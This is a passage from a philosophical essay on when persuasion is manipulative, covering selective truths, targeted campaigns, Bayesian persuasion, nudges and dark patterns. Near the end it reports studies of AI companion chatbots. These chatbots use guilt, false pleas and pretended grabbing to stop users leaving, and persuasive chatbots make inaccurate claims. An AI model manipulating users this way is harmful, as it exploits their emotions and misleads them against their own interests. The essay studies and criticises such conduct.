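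The philosopher Stephen John argues that scientists addressing the public should assert only what is well established in their field, but that they need not always be open about how science works. He thinks many people have an idealised picture of science, so when they learn that scientists ordinarily leave some data sets out of an analysis, for example, they may wrongly stop believing in global warming. John concludes that scientists can have good reason to hide such practices. He would even let a scientist give a policymaker a spuriously precise estimate if a more honest one would seem too complicated to act on.

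The precise estimate goes beyond giving true reasons. Hiding the practices, however, is what Anna does to Bob on a much larger scale, and Breakey objects that experts owe the public the same respect as everyone else does. McKenna objects to treating people as "simple repositories for true beliefs", and adds that if science sceptics mainly doubt scientists' motives rather than the scientific method, as John himself thinks, a scientist who conceals things gives them good evidence that they were right. McKenna concedes that climate change may be dangerous enough to justify concealment, but thinks the argument would not apply to most other subjects.

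### True reasons for a false belief

Anna believes what she is arguing for, but Mitchell and Douglas describe a persuader, Daphne, who doesn't. Daphne has just walked past a shop and seen that it is closed, but for her own purposes she wants Charles to think it is open. She tells him that the shop is normally open at this time, that the opening hours on the sign in its window include the present hour, and that today is a weekday. All of this is true and is evidence that the shop is open, so Charles reasons sensibly to the false belief that it is.

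This case meets Mitchell and Douglas's conditions for rational persuasion. Daphne gives Charles genuine reasons and he is persuaded because he recognises them, as she intended. She also deceives him, and on Noggle's definition manipulates him, because she is trying to give him a belief she knows is false. The case makes it hard to maintain that a persuader who sticks to true and relevant reasons never manipulates.

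Mitchell and Douglas list five features that make other kinds of influence, such as coercion and deception, pro tanto wrong. An influence may interfere with the target's autonomy, lead the target to make a mistake, treat the target as less than a moral or rational equal, or cause harm. The persuader may also lack the standing to exert it, as when a stranger interrupts a couple's argument to say which of them is at fault. Mitchell and Douglas argue only that rational persuasion can have these features, and that when it does, being rational doesn't stop it from being wrong. They don't try to rank the features or show that there are no others.

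Daphne leads Charles into a mistake, and wastes his time if he walks to the shop. In another of their examples, the problem is standing. Bertha has just learned that she is pregnant and is unsure whether to have an abortion. Alice, an acquaintance, has a firm opinion and good arguments for it, and offers them unasked. She speaks too soon, as Peter does, and she hardly knows Bertha. Waiting until Bertha had made her decision and booked an appointment might be worse still, because Alice would then imply that Bertha had decided wrongly.

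### A different message for each audience

Mitchell and Douglas take their political example from Claudia Mills. A politician talks about jobs to conservative voters in a blue-collar neighbourhood and doesn't mention his support for gay rights. He mentions that support at a rally with a gay and lesbian group, but not his plan to cut government funding for AIDS research. He mentions the cuts only to a group that wants to reduce the deficit, and he says nothing false to anyone.

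Mills thinks this is acceptable, since no politician can cover every policy at every event, and it is reasonable to concentrate on what each audience cares about most. Mitchell and Douglas reply that the politician leaves out AIDS research because mentioning it would lose him votes, even though the gay and lesbian group may care about it as much as gay rights. They think he misleads his listeners, who expect to hear what matters to them and so will assume that he has nothing important to say about medical research. He also arguably fails to treat them as moral equals, because he uses them to get elected without giving them a fair chance to judge him.

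Breakey's exemption for open advocacy may not cover this politician, who tells each group only about the policies it likes. Everyone knows that politicians argue for one side, so voters expect a candidate to leave out his opponents' arguments, which they can hear from the opponents. But when he leaves out some of his own policies, someone has to compare his speeches to find out what he stands for.

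The comparison is harder to make online, and the candidate doesn't even need to change his arguments. Mitchell (2024), in *A Too Intimate Internet*, imagines a candidate who resolves to campaign honestly, using only well-reasoned arguments based on evidence. The candidate then uses data about voters to show each voter only the arguments most likely to persuade them.

Mitchell explains what is wrong with this using the philosopher Paul Grice's theory of conversation. Grice thought that people in conversation normally assume certain rules, including that speakers should be as informative as the purpose of the conversation requires. If a driver asks me the way to the station, and I say it is at the end of the next road without adding that the road is one-way and cars can't reach it from here, I have told the truth but misled the driver. The candidate's voters likewise assume that he would have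 mentioned anything else he cared about, so each of them mistakes the part of his programme they see for the whole.

Grice also thought that speakers should be brief, so perhaps the candidate is only sparing voters a long list of policies. Mitchell replies that targeting does not make the campaign any briefer. A voter who sees the same argument about jobs in twenty advertisements could have seen twenty different arguments in the same time.

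A better reply is that voters may learn to expect targeting. If everyone knew that candidates showed each person a different selection, nobody would mistake their own selection for the whole. But a voter who knows this still doesn't know what the candidate has kept from her, and can't easily find out.

It is unclear how much targeting affects elections. Mitchell and Douglas cite a study by Haenschen, which found that Facebook advertisements before the 2018 midterm elections in Texas had little overall effect on turnout, though those about abortion raised it by 1.86 percentage points among women in competitive districts. Other work they cite found that the advantage of precise targeting was small and depended heavily on context. These results bear on how much harm targeting does, but not on the complaint that it misleads people, since voters who would have supported the candidate anyway have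 still received only some of the relevant information.

### Blaming the platform

Mitchell and Douglas think several features of the internet encourage wrongful rational persuasion: the amount of material, the number of people connected, the speed, how precisely messages reach particular users, and people's willingness to type things they wouldn't say to someone's face. They return to Bertha, who now follows an online celebrity called Alice. Bertha wants to think about her pregnancy alone for a while and asks nobody for advice. But her online activity suggests that she may be considering an abortion, so an algorithm shows her Alice's videos, which argue for one of the options.

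Mitchell and Douglas assume that if anyone wrongs Bertha, it is the person who posted the message. That seems unfair to Alice, who may have made the videos a year ago for people who wanted them and doesn't know that Bertha exists. The videos are intrusive because they reached Bertha that week, and the algorithm determined that timing.

In the published reply *Toxic Online Environments are what Makes Rational Persuasion Become Wrongful*, Marin (2024) accepts Mitchell and Douglas's argument but puts most of the blame on the online environment. Suppose you want to eat more healthily and look for advice online. One camp recommends a high-fat diet and the other a high-carbohydrate diet. They disagree about which blood test best predicts health, and both cite scientific studies. You can't judge which studies are stronger, so you may well side with whichever camp you find first. You have then changed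 your diet for factual and relevant reasons, perhaps with serious effects on your health.

Marin thinks platforms do harm by encouraging people to trust their own reasoning on subjects where general intelligence is not enough. Mitchell and Douglas ask whether persuaders have the standing to persuade, and Marin would also ask whether readers have the standing to decide. Marin thinks it is sensible in this case for readers to remain agnostic and do what their doctor recommends. That fits Scanlon's view of autonomy, which allows people to rely on others' judgement if they have good reasons to trust it.

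The reply deals well with the diet debate, in which everyone may be sincere and no single persuader has necessarily wronged you. But it can't explain all the cases. Mills described her politician in 1995, when he had to give his speeches in person, and Daphne only needed to talk to Charles. A good environment would have made both of them easier to catch, but they would still have been misleading people.

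### The prosecutor's test

A persuader can sometimes benefit from choosing the evidence even if the target knows exactly how he chose it. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) proves this with an example from the courts. A prosecutor wants a judge to convict, whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers the two errors equally bad, so she will convict if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. Before any investigation, both think it is 0.3.

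The prosecutor decides, for instance, which forensic tests to order and which witnesses to call. The law requires him to report the full result honestly, and the judge knows how he designed the investigation. We can think of the investigation as a single test that comes out positive or negative.

If he orders no test, the judge acquits everyone, because guilt is less likely than innocence. If he orders a perfect test, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. But he can do better with a worse test. His best choice always gives a positive result for the guilty and also gives one for 3/7 of the innocent. Bayes's rule, which says how to revise a probability in the light of evidence, gives the probability of guilt after a positive result:

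(0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

That is just enough for a conviction. (Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the judge convicts when the two options seem equally good. If she didn't, the prosecutor could make the test very slightly more accurate.) The results for every hundred defendants are as follows.

| Investigation | 30 guilty defendants | 70 innocent defendants | Convictions | Correct verdicts |
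|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | All acquitted | All acquitted | 0 | 70 |
| The prosecutor's test | All convicted | 30 convicted, 40 acquitted | 60 | 70 |
| A perfect test | All convicted | All acquitted | 30 | 100 |

The judge convicts 60 of every 100 defendants while knowing that 70 are innocent, and she makes no mistake in her reasoning. She would have acquitted everyone without the test, so the prosecutor loses nothing when it clears 40 innocent people. He gets 60 convictions because the test groups the other 30 innocent defendants with the 30 guilty ones, and she convicts them all.

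The test gives the judge real information, and she changes her verdict in most cases because of it. Yet she is right 70% of the time with or without it, because per 100 cases it replaces thirty wrongful acquittals with thirty wrongful convictions. Honest evidence from an interested party can therefore change people's decisions a great deal without improving them.

A stricter judge would get better evidence but would not gain from it either. Suppose she convicts only when the probability of guilt is at least 0.9, because she thinks a wrongful conviction is nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. The best test for the prosecutor would then give a positive result for one in twenty-one innocent defendants. With that test, she would convict about three innocent people per hundred defendants on average. Without it, she would acquit thirty guilty ones, which is equally bad by her own standards.

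The prosecutor does not manipulate the judge on either Noggle's definition or the hidden-influence view, because he hides nothing from her and causes her no false belief. Breakey would also exempt him, since the prosecutor is openly an advocate and suppresses nothing. Klenk might disagree, because the prosecutor chose the test for the convictions it would produce and didn't care how well it revealed the truth. But the judge has little to complain about. She knows how strongly a positive result indicates guilt, and she is no worse off than if he had ordered no test. The thirty innocent people in prison, whom he never persuaded of anything, have a much stronger complaint.

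All this depends on the judge knowing how the test works. Suppose she wrongly believes that only one innocent person in ten tests positive. After a positive result, she will think the probability of guilt is about 0.81 when it is 0.5, and the prosecutor can exploit that error without saying anything false about the defendant. Like Bob, she hears only true evidence but gives it too much weight because she doesn't know how someone selected it.

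### Hard to find, easy to accept

Bob could protect himself by working out what a different selection of facts would suggest. A mathematical result in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (Wojtowicz, 2024) helps explain why people rarely do this, even when all the facts are public.

Suppose a persuader has a list of facts and wants to select some that will make an audience at least, say, 90% confident of a claim. Wojtowicz showed that deciding whether such a selection exists is NP-complete. It is easy to check whether a given selection is persuasive enough. But if, as most computer scientists assume, some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check, then no quick method is sure to find a persuasive selection whenever one exists. Thirty facts allow more than a billion selections, and each further fact doubles the number.

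The persuader can't judge the facts one at a time, because each can change how people interpret the others. A man who bought petrol on the day of a fire looks suspicious until we learn that he mowed his lawn that afternoon. Wojtowicz thinks this difficulty helps explain why law, politics and advertising have employed so many clever people, and wrote the paper partly because AI may soon do their work much more cheaply.

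The result concerns the worst case, and Wojtowicz notes that cherry-picking is sometimes easy. Someone who wants to exaggerate the average height in a town can report only the tallest residents. The listener in this model is also more trusting than Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge, since she updates on the facts she hears without asking why the speaker chose them.

Many real listeners are like that, and the result suggests why it is unfair to tell them to look after themselves. Finding a selection of facts that points the other way can be as hard for the listener as finding the original one was for the persuader, who had more time and a stronger motive. A rival historian may find the bribe in the archives, but an ordinary reader who checks the biography will find that its facts are all correct and together support the biographer's conclusion.

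## Whether influence without argument can respect reason: nudges and persuasive design

A slanted biography at least gives its readers reasons, though selected ones. The default setting on a form and the order of dishes in a cafeteria influence people without giving any argument. This kind of influence could still respect people's reason, because people sometimes respond sensibly to things nobody has put into words. They also sometimes accept an argument without thinking about it, so giving them one may not be enough to respect their reason.

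### Two routes to a changed mind

The elaboration likelihood model, a well-known psychological theory of persuasion, helps to explain this. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, who developed it, use "elaboration" to mean thinking about the merits of an issue. People who are willing and able to do that take the central route, weighing what a message says and changing their minds if it convinces them. Others take the peripheral route and rely on something quicker, such as who is speaking or what their party thinks. According to McKenna, people are more likely to think hard about an issue if it matters to them personally, if they expect to have to justify their view, or if they are ambivalent about it.

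Petty, Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman tested the idea in 1981. They told students that their university might introduce an exam required for graduation, either the following year or in ten years. Each student heard strong or weak arguments for the exam, which supposedly came either from a commission led by a Princeton professor or from a class at a local high school. Students who might have to take the exam responded mainly to the quality of the arguments, while those who would have left by then responded mainly to the source.

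The peripheral route can also be rational. Students the exam would never affect had little reason to study the arguments, and an education professor probably does know more about exams than a high-school class. The model describes how much effort people make, not whether they have good grounds for their conclusions.

McKenna points out that a message can be full of arguments and still persuade people for some other reason. One reader might skim a report with two hundred footnotes and decide that anything so thorough must be right. Another might read every word but give the arguments extra weight because the conclusion suits their politics. By Mitchell and Douglas's definition, the report's author has not rationally persuaded the reader who skimmed it.

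Conversely, a viewer who thinks hard about what McKenna's film on factory farming shows has taken the central route without hearing an argument. The quality of the viewer's reasons depends partly on the footage. If the makers filmed fifty farms and used only the worst one, the viewer has the same complaint as Bob, who heard only the facts Anna selected.

McKenna's other example comes from Dan Kahan, who studies why people with different values disagree about science. Kahan suggests presenting climate change to conservative audiences as an opportunity for businesses to develop new technology. McKenna thinks people persuaded this way can be fully rational, because their values had been stopping them from appreciating the evidence and the new frame removes that obstacle.

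That is right only if it is the evidence that then persuades people. The profit in solving a problem is no evidence that the problem exists. Suppose one factory owner hears Kahan's kind of speech and goes on to read about rising temperatures with an open mind. The speech has helped her respond to reasons. Another thinks of the subsidies and starts believing in climate change without looking into it. He has reached a true belief in a way that could just as easily have given him a false one. The speaker said the same thing to both, so we can't tell from the speech alone whether it engaged its listeners' reason.

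### The surgeon's two figures

The surgeon who quotes a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% death rate relies on an effect that Barbara McNeil and her colleagues demonstrated in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982). They asked 238 patients with chronic illnesses, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. As *Flipping Patients and Frames* explains, surgery had a clear advantage over five years but a slightly higher immediate risk. Some participants read how many of every 100 patients would be alive at each stage, and others read how many would have died.

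| | Surgery: alive | Surgery: dead | Radiation: alive | Radiation: dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After treatment | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| After one year | 68 | 32 | 77 | 23 |
| After five years | 34 | 66 | 22 | 78 |

In all three groups, people who read the survival figures chose surgery much more often. *Puzzle*, a teaching exercise on Statistics.com, reports that 84% of physicians chose surgery when they read about survival and 50% when they read about deaths, so medical training evidently offers little protection against the effect.

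In a real consultation, someone chooses which figure to mention, and the patient may learn something from that choice. So the participants may not have been irrational, even though the two sets of figures state the same facts.

### Defaults as advice

The philosopher Neil Levy uses this idea to defend nudging. In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink*, he argues that nudges typically give people reasons, though not in the form of arguments. Suppose an employer enrols new staff in a pension scheme unless they opt out. The staff can infer that whoever set this up thinks joining is a good idea for most people, so the default is an implicit recommendation. Levy calls this higher-order evidence, which here means evidence of what other people have concluded rather than direct evidence about the merits of pensions. Someone who takes a friend's advice about a restaurant relies on the same kind of evidence, and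 few people would say the friend has bypassed their reason. Similarly, a surgeon who says that 90% of patients survive seems to favour the operation.

Levy uses this idea to reinterpret experiments that seem to show bias. In one, 54% of lung specialists who read about a patient said they would order a CT scan. Others read the same description but learned that another doctor had already ordered the scan, and only 29% of them cancelled it. The experimenters called this a bias because they thought only the clinical facts should have mattered. Levy replies that a qualified colleague's decision is evidence too. He also finds it reasonable that people rely more on defaults when they are tired or distracted, since we should give more weight to advice when we are temporarily bad at judging for ourselves.

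Sometimes there is no recommendation behind the default. Officials in Australia draw the order of candidates on the ballot by lot, and a few voters number the candidates from top to bottom. By one estimate, these voters make up 0.7% of the total, enough to decide some seats. Levy suggests that candidates near the top gain votes partly because people take the order for a recommendation. He says that a mechanism for responding to reasons has misfired here, as conscious deliberation sometimes does.

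Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch take the opposite view in *To Nudge or Not to Nudge* (2010). They think nudges typically work by exploiting flaws in how people make decisions, such as inertia. When such a nudge succeeds, the choice partly reflects the designer's tactics rather than the person's own assessment of the options, so the person has less control over the choice even though every option remains open.

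Evidence about pensions partly supports both sides. In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied an American company that began to enrol new employees in its pension scheme automatically. Many more of them joined, and a substantial number kept the default contribution rate and investment fund, a combination that few earlier employees had chosen. Madrian and Shea attributed this partly to inertia and partly to employees treating the default as investment advice.

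Levy's account fits an employee who reads the form, assumes that the company has picked something sensible and leaves the box ticked. But as Koralus (2025) points out in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, some people keep a default because they never look at the paperwork. They can't be following a recommendation they haven't seen. *Beyond Standard Defaults* summarises other explanations of default effects, namely that people dislike giving up what they already have and that accepting a default saves effort. Hausman and Welch seem right about employees who never open the form, and Levy about those who read it, although the company treated them all alike.

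Even a careful employee can go wrong by following a bad recommendation. A company might set a low default contribution rate to save money, and staff who take this as advice will save too little. Levy accepts that bad defaults undermine autonomy, but thinks they do so in the same way as bad arguments. In a post for the Oxford Uehiro Centre, he suggests paying more attention to who is nudging us. That is harder when the recommendation is implicit. A patient whose surgeon says "I would have the operation" knows this is advice and can ask for the reasons, but a patient who is only told the survival rate may follow the advice without realising she has received any.

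Even if it is rational to respond to a nudge, the nudge may still be impermissible. McKenna suspects that people resist nudging partly because its defenders treat these two questions as one. Craig's doctor gave him good arguments and still failed to respect him. Douglas argues in *If Nudges Treat Their Targets as Rational Agents, Nonconsensual Neurointerventions Can Too* that if defences like Levy's succeed, some interventions in people's brains without their consent also treat them as rational agents. Suppose a company put something in the office coffee that helped its staff weigh their future needs more accurately. The staff might respond to their reasons better than before, but they would still be right to be furious.

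Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, accepts that people can reason well while someone nudges them. Many of their rules of thumb are good, and they can drop a rule when they see a better way to decide. But Parmer worries that designers can rely on this ability to lead people towards the designers' own ends. Renzo makes a similar complaint about manipulators, who need their targets to reason.

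Levy's account doesn't seem to fit one of the most famous nudges, the picture of a fly placed in some urinals because men tend to aim at it and splash less. McKenna observes that the fly gives no reason to think splashing is bad, so it is hard to see the fly as a recommendation. Critics of nudging say that devices like this manipulate people by bypassing their critical capacities entirely.

Yet a man who aims at the fly seems to have little to complain about. Gigerenzer (2015), in *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, classes the fly with other everyday designs that invite a particular action, such as the stripes on Chicago highways that make drivers slow down. A flat plate on a door likewise makes people push without giving them an argument for pushing. The man probably had no opinion about where to aim, and would be amused to learn what the fly was for. An influence that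 offers no argument therefore need not disrespect people's reason, if it leaves alone the judgements they would want to make for themselves. How much to save for old age is one of those judgements, so an employer has to take more care in influencing it than a designer does in adding a fly to a urinal.

### When some framing is unavoidable

Defenders of nudging often say that objecting is pointless because every choice has to be presented in some way. An employer has to either enrol people automatically or not, and a cafeteria has to put something at eye level.

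The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation replies with an example. A man on his way to a job interview is in a subway car so crowded that passengers can't help bumping into one another. He uses the crowding to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. The fact that some bumping was unavoidable doesn't excuse him for deliberately pushing his rival off the train.

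The story shows that an influence can be wrong even if something similar would have happened by accident, but not that deliberate framing is always wrong. An employer who has to set some default does nothing wrong by choosing the one that is better for most of the staff. The man on the train, however, could have stood still, so it matters whether a less manipulative alternative was available.

An alternative to the nudge is often available. The employer could require new staff to tick "yes" or "no" before they continue. Koralus admits that requiring an answer for every choice would exhaust people's attention, so it is best to do this only for important ones. The surgeon could give both figures, although one of them has to come first. In *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, participants who read both survival and mortality figures were more inclined to choose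 surgery than those who read only the mortality figures. *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients*, a systematic review, describes a trial with a similar result for a treatment that was more effective but also more toxic. If this holds generally, a surgeon who favours an operation can give both figures without putting many patients off.

Koralus also doubts that framing effects are as common as the defence assumes. Researchers have to work hard to find reliable ones, and some weaken with experience. Cass Sunstein, who developed the idea of nudging with Richard Thaler, counts even a gust of wind or a full moon as part of the "architecture" that shapes our choices. Koralus replies that this is like calling the uncharted Amazon rainforest garden architecture and concluding that garden architecture is inevitable. Every choice has some setting, but that doesn't mean somebody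 has to design it to produce a particular result.

### Do nudges work?

Nudges would be much less worrying if they hardly affected anyone. In *The Effectiveness of Nudging* (2022), Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined more than 440 results from over 200 studies and found an average effect of d = 0.43, meaning that people who were nudged differed from those who weren't by 0.43 standard deviations. Researchers conventionally call a d of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. They also found signs of publication bias, which arises when studies that find an effect are more likely to be published.

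Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed the data that year in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. Their correction reduced the average effect to d = 0.04, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.14, and they concluded that no evidence remained that nudges work in general. But the effects varied widely, so some nudges may work well even if the average one does almost nothing. According to *Framing the Default*, 223 of the 447 nudges in the analysis were defaults, and these had no clear overall effect either. That is surprising given what happened at the company Madrian and Shea studied, but an average over very different defaults is weak evidence about any particular one.

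Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos largely avoided publication bias in *RCTs to Scale* (2022) by obtaining the full records of two American organisations that test nudges for governments. The 126 trials covered about 23 million people, and many of the nudges were letters or emails. On average, the nudges raised the share of people who did what the government wanted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals. The lower figure is probably the best guide to what a typical government nudge achieves. Any one person can easily resist a nudge this weak, but it would still change what 14,000 people in a million do.

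The average effect of a nudge can also obscure who responds to it. Koralus cites research in which warning labels for sugary drinks had only a small effect on people with poor self-control, but a larger effect on people without self-control problems who disliked seeing the labels.

### Designing for behaviour

People who design nudges usually claim to be helping those they influence, but commercial designers may have other aims. B. J. Fogg, who founded a laboratory at Stanford to study how computers can change what people think and do, described this field in *Persuasive Technology* (2003). He defined persuasive technology to exclude coercion and deception, and included a chapter on ethics. Fogg later proposed a model in which people do something when they are motivated, able and prompted to do it at the same moment. A designer can therefore encourage a behaviour by increasing motivation,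 making the behaviour easier or timing the prompt better.

Reasons have no special role in this model. An accurate account of running's benefits might motivate someone to run, but so might a flattering badge. A prompt usually gives no new reason, though it can remind people of one they already have. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* gives the example of a reminder to book a dental check-up, which a forgetful patient would probably welcome. The late-night message that brings lonely users back to a platform is also a well-timed prompt, but many of them would have preferred to sleep.

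Some designers go further and use dark patterns, which are interfaces made deliberately confusing or obstructive. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz (2021) measured how well dark patterns work. They gave American adults a privacy survey and then told them, falsely, that they would be enrolled in a data-protection plan unless they declined. The plan would be free for six months and then cost either $2.99 or $8.99 a month.

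- A control group could simply accept or decline, and 11% accepted.
- A second group saw mild dark patterns. They could "accept and continue", which the screen marked as recommended, or look for other options. To decline, they had to say that they did not want to protect their data. In this group, 26% accepted.
- A third group saw aggressive dark patterns. People who tried to decline had to sit through pages of information about identity theft, with a countdown on each, and then answer a confusingly worded question. In this group, 42% accepted.

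The word "recommended" gives users a reason of Levy's kind, though a poor one, because it comes from the company selling the plan. The countdowns, like nagging, give people a reason to accept the plan just to escape, but no reason to want it. The confusing question gives them no reason, since it works only if they misread it. Luguri and Strahilevitz also found that price made no difference to whether people who saw dark patterns accepted the plan. Price is an obvious reason to decline a service, so the design seems to have made people less responsive to reasons.

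In a second experiment, hiding information, obstructing users and asking trick questions worked best. Loaded language worked moderately well, and messages urging people to act now did not work. In the first experiment, the aggressive design made people angry. The mild design more than doubled the number who accepted without angering people, and it was particularly effective on those with less education.

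### Companions that won't say goodbye

An interface can also influence people by talking to them. AI companions are chatbots that offer friendship, romance or emotional support, and many of the companies behind them earn more if users stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined what these chatbots say when a user tries to leave. They had a language model play the user in 200 short conversations on each of six popular apps and end each one with a farewell. They judged 37% of the replies from five of the apps to be manipulative, ranging from 14% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, produced none. Companies can evidently build companions that don't manipulate users who say goodbye, though the audit can't show whether the other companies intended their chatbots to do so.

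De Freitas and colleagues then tested their own chatbot on 1,161 American adults, who talked to it for fifteen minutes and sent it a farewell. The chatbot replied with either an ordinary goodbye or one of five messages taken from the audit. Participants could then leave or keep talking.

| The chatbot's reply | Further messages (average) | Further seconds (average) |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
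| It wants to say one more thing | 3.60 | 98 |
| It pretends to grab the user's arm and forbids them to go | 1.59 | 63 |
| It complains that it didn't get an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| It says the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 |
| It says it exists only for the user and begs them to stay | 0.93 | 42 |

Participants also described how they felt when they read the reply. Curiosity helped explain why they stayed to hear one more thing. Anger helped explain the extra messages after all five replies, but not the extra time, perhaps because people wrote a quick protest and left. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people kept talking, even after a plea to stay. But these participants had started talking to the chatbot only fifteen minutes earlier, and guilt might matter more to someone who has talked to a companion every night for a year.

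The comparison may exaggerate how much the messages manipulated people. "One more thing" invites an answer in a way that a goodbye doesn't, so some extra messages would be normal between friends. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations that continued. About three-quarters of the users had repeated that they were leaving, and 43% had replied politely.

Of the five replies, the offer to say one more thing comes closest to giving a reason. Staying is sensible if the chatbot has something worth hearing. But an app that sends this message whenever someone tries to leave, whether or not it has anything to add, fails to track reasons in Gorin's sense. The plea would give users a strong reason to stay if it were true, since we owe something to a being that exists only for us, but it is false because a commercial companion app serves many users. Telling people that they are leaving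 too soon, or that they didn't answer a question, gives them very little reason to stay, and the imaginary hand on the arm gives them none.

In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies and rated a fictional app. The begging and the grabbing made people much more likely to say they would stop using the app. The offer to say one more thing did not, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral reply. A company that relied on complaints and cancellations to detect manipulation would therefore miss the most effective tactic.

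### Questions instead of steering

Koralus expects AI systems to help people with more and more of their decisions, and he thinks people will need this help because there will be too many to handle alone. But he fears that people nudged by these systems will end up living by priorities that aren't their own, in a kind of "autocomplete for life".

Personalised nudges worry Koralus in particular. Sunstein has suggested that AI could fit nudges to individuals, which might solve the problem with the drinks labels. Koralus replies that people can argue publicly about a label because they have all seen it. If each person receives a different nudge, they have no shared experience to discuss, and holding the designers to account becomes much harder. He also thinks defaults can make people worse at adapting. Employees with final-salary pensions had little need to plan, which probably left them less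 prepared when such pensions became rarer.

Koralus proposes that AI systems should help people by asking questions, as a good philosophy tutor does. Suppose a student thinks that knowledge is justified true belief. Her tutor asks about someone who correctly believes it is noon because a stopped watch reads twelve. Most people decide that this person doesn't know the time, and so change their minds about the definition. The tutor supplied the question, but the student's new view is her own, because she would have reached it in the same way if she had thought of the question herself. Koralus calls the aim erotetic equilibrium, a state in which no question from an appropriate range would change your judgement.

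Koralus acknowledges that questions can manipulate too. In one of his examples, a customer in a hurry would normally order fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby. The delivery app asks, "Have you seen what's most popular today in your area?" Worried about missing out, the customer orders the popular choice instead, although popularity wouldn't matter to them on reflection. Koralus therefore requires that the system itself seek the truth and ask questions to help the user find it.

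Even a sincere questioner has to choose which questions to ask. Koralus says that a tutor's own opinions will influence the choice, but that students remain free to answer differently. That freedom gives some protection, but Anna could still lead Bob to her view on abortion by asking him only the questions that favour it. His new belief would withstand those questions but might not withstand others. Koralus answers that communities of truth-seekers develop a shared sense of which questions matter, and that users should own their AI systems and choose which communities these draw on. But conspiracy theorists also share a sense of which questions matter, and a user might choose their community. Koralus concedes that nobody can finally settle which questions are appropriate, because doing so would take another inquiry.

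Questioning also takes time. Someone who asks what to have for dinner usually wants a suggestion, and Koralus agrees that endless questions would leave people unable to decide anything. He recommends arranging our surroundings so that we would stand by our quick choices, for example by stocking the fridge carefully. But this amounts to setting good defaults for ourselves, so his proposal limits nudging more than it replaces it.

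Koralus doubts that anyone would buy an AI agent that showed them gruesome health warnings. Yet people set their alarm clocks ten minutes fast, and some pay for apps that lock them out of their phones. Someone who has already decided to quit smoking may not need another question about it, and might prefer an assistant that shows them pictures of damaged lungs, as long as they can turn it off.

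## Whether persuasive success tracks truth: evidence from conversational AI

Aristotle thought that what is true is usually easier to prove and more persuasive. If so, skilled persuaders are less worrying, because their skill works best when they have the better case. Plato thought that rhetoric could persuade people whether or not the claim was true, which would mean that Gorgias could have talked patients out of a cure as easily as into one.

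Studying human speakers makes it hard to tell whether persuasive success tracks truth, because the person defending the truth may also be better informed, more sincere or more talented. Chatbots make this easier because researchers can tell the same language model to argue for either side, to keep to the facts or invent them, and to state its aim or hide it. These experiments also avoid the question of whether machines can have intentions, since they measure only changes in people's opinions.

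### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest study so far is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 language models for about nine minutes, and rated the statement again. The researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

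Each model received one of eight instructions, chosen at random. The basic instruction was only to be as persuasive as possible. Others described techniques from research on persuasion, such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values, or deep canvassing, which Campos compares with benevolent persuasiveness. The instruction to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. Deep canvassing and the appeal to moral values did worse than the basic one. Giving the model information about the listener added only 0.4 points on average.

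Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) describes experiments on elections that found a similar pattern. Chatbots moved supporters of Donald Trump almost four points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, and opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to ten. Chatbots told not to use facts were far less persuasive. David Rand, one of the researchers, said this goes against the common view that people ignore facts that conflict with their political loyalties.

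All this suggests that people respond to evidence, or at least to what looks like evidence, but some of what the models told them was wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of the models' claims and rated 81% of them accurate. They did most of the checking with another AI model, whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. Changes that made a model more persuasive tended to make it less accurate. For example, one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was more persuasive when told to use information, and it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions. But its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. People who talked to the more persuasive version may have learned more truths, since they heard roughly fifteen accurate claims instead of fewer than eight, but they also heard about ten inaccurate claims instead of about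 two.

The inaccurate claims don't seem to explain why the models were persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was not detectably more persuasive. Across the whole study, the number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. Perhaps a model that has to keep producing evidence runs out of good evidence and continues with bad evidence. That would be closer to what Klenk calls carelessness than to lying.

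We can't tell from the study whether the models moved people towards the truth, because most political opinions are not simply true or false. To test that, we need a subject where one side is clearly wrong.

### One model on both sides of a conspiracy theory

In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that talking to a chatbot could weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* explains that the chatbot asked people why they believed a theory and answered with evidence that addressed their reasons. It had plenty of evidence to draw on, because people have been debunking stories about UFOs and the Illuminati for decades.

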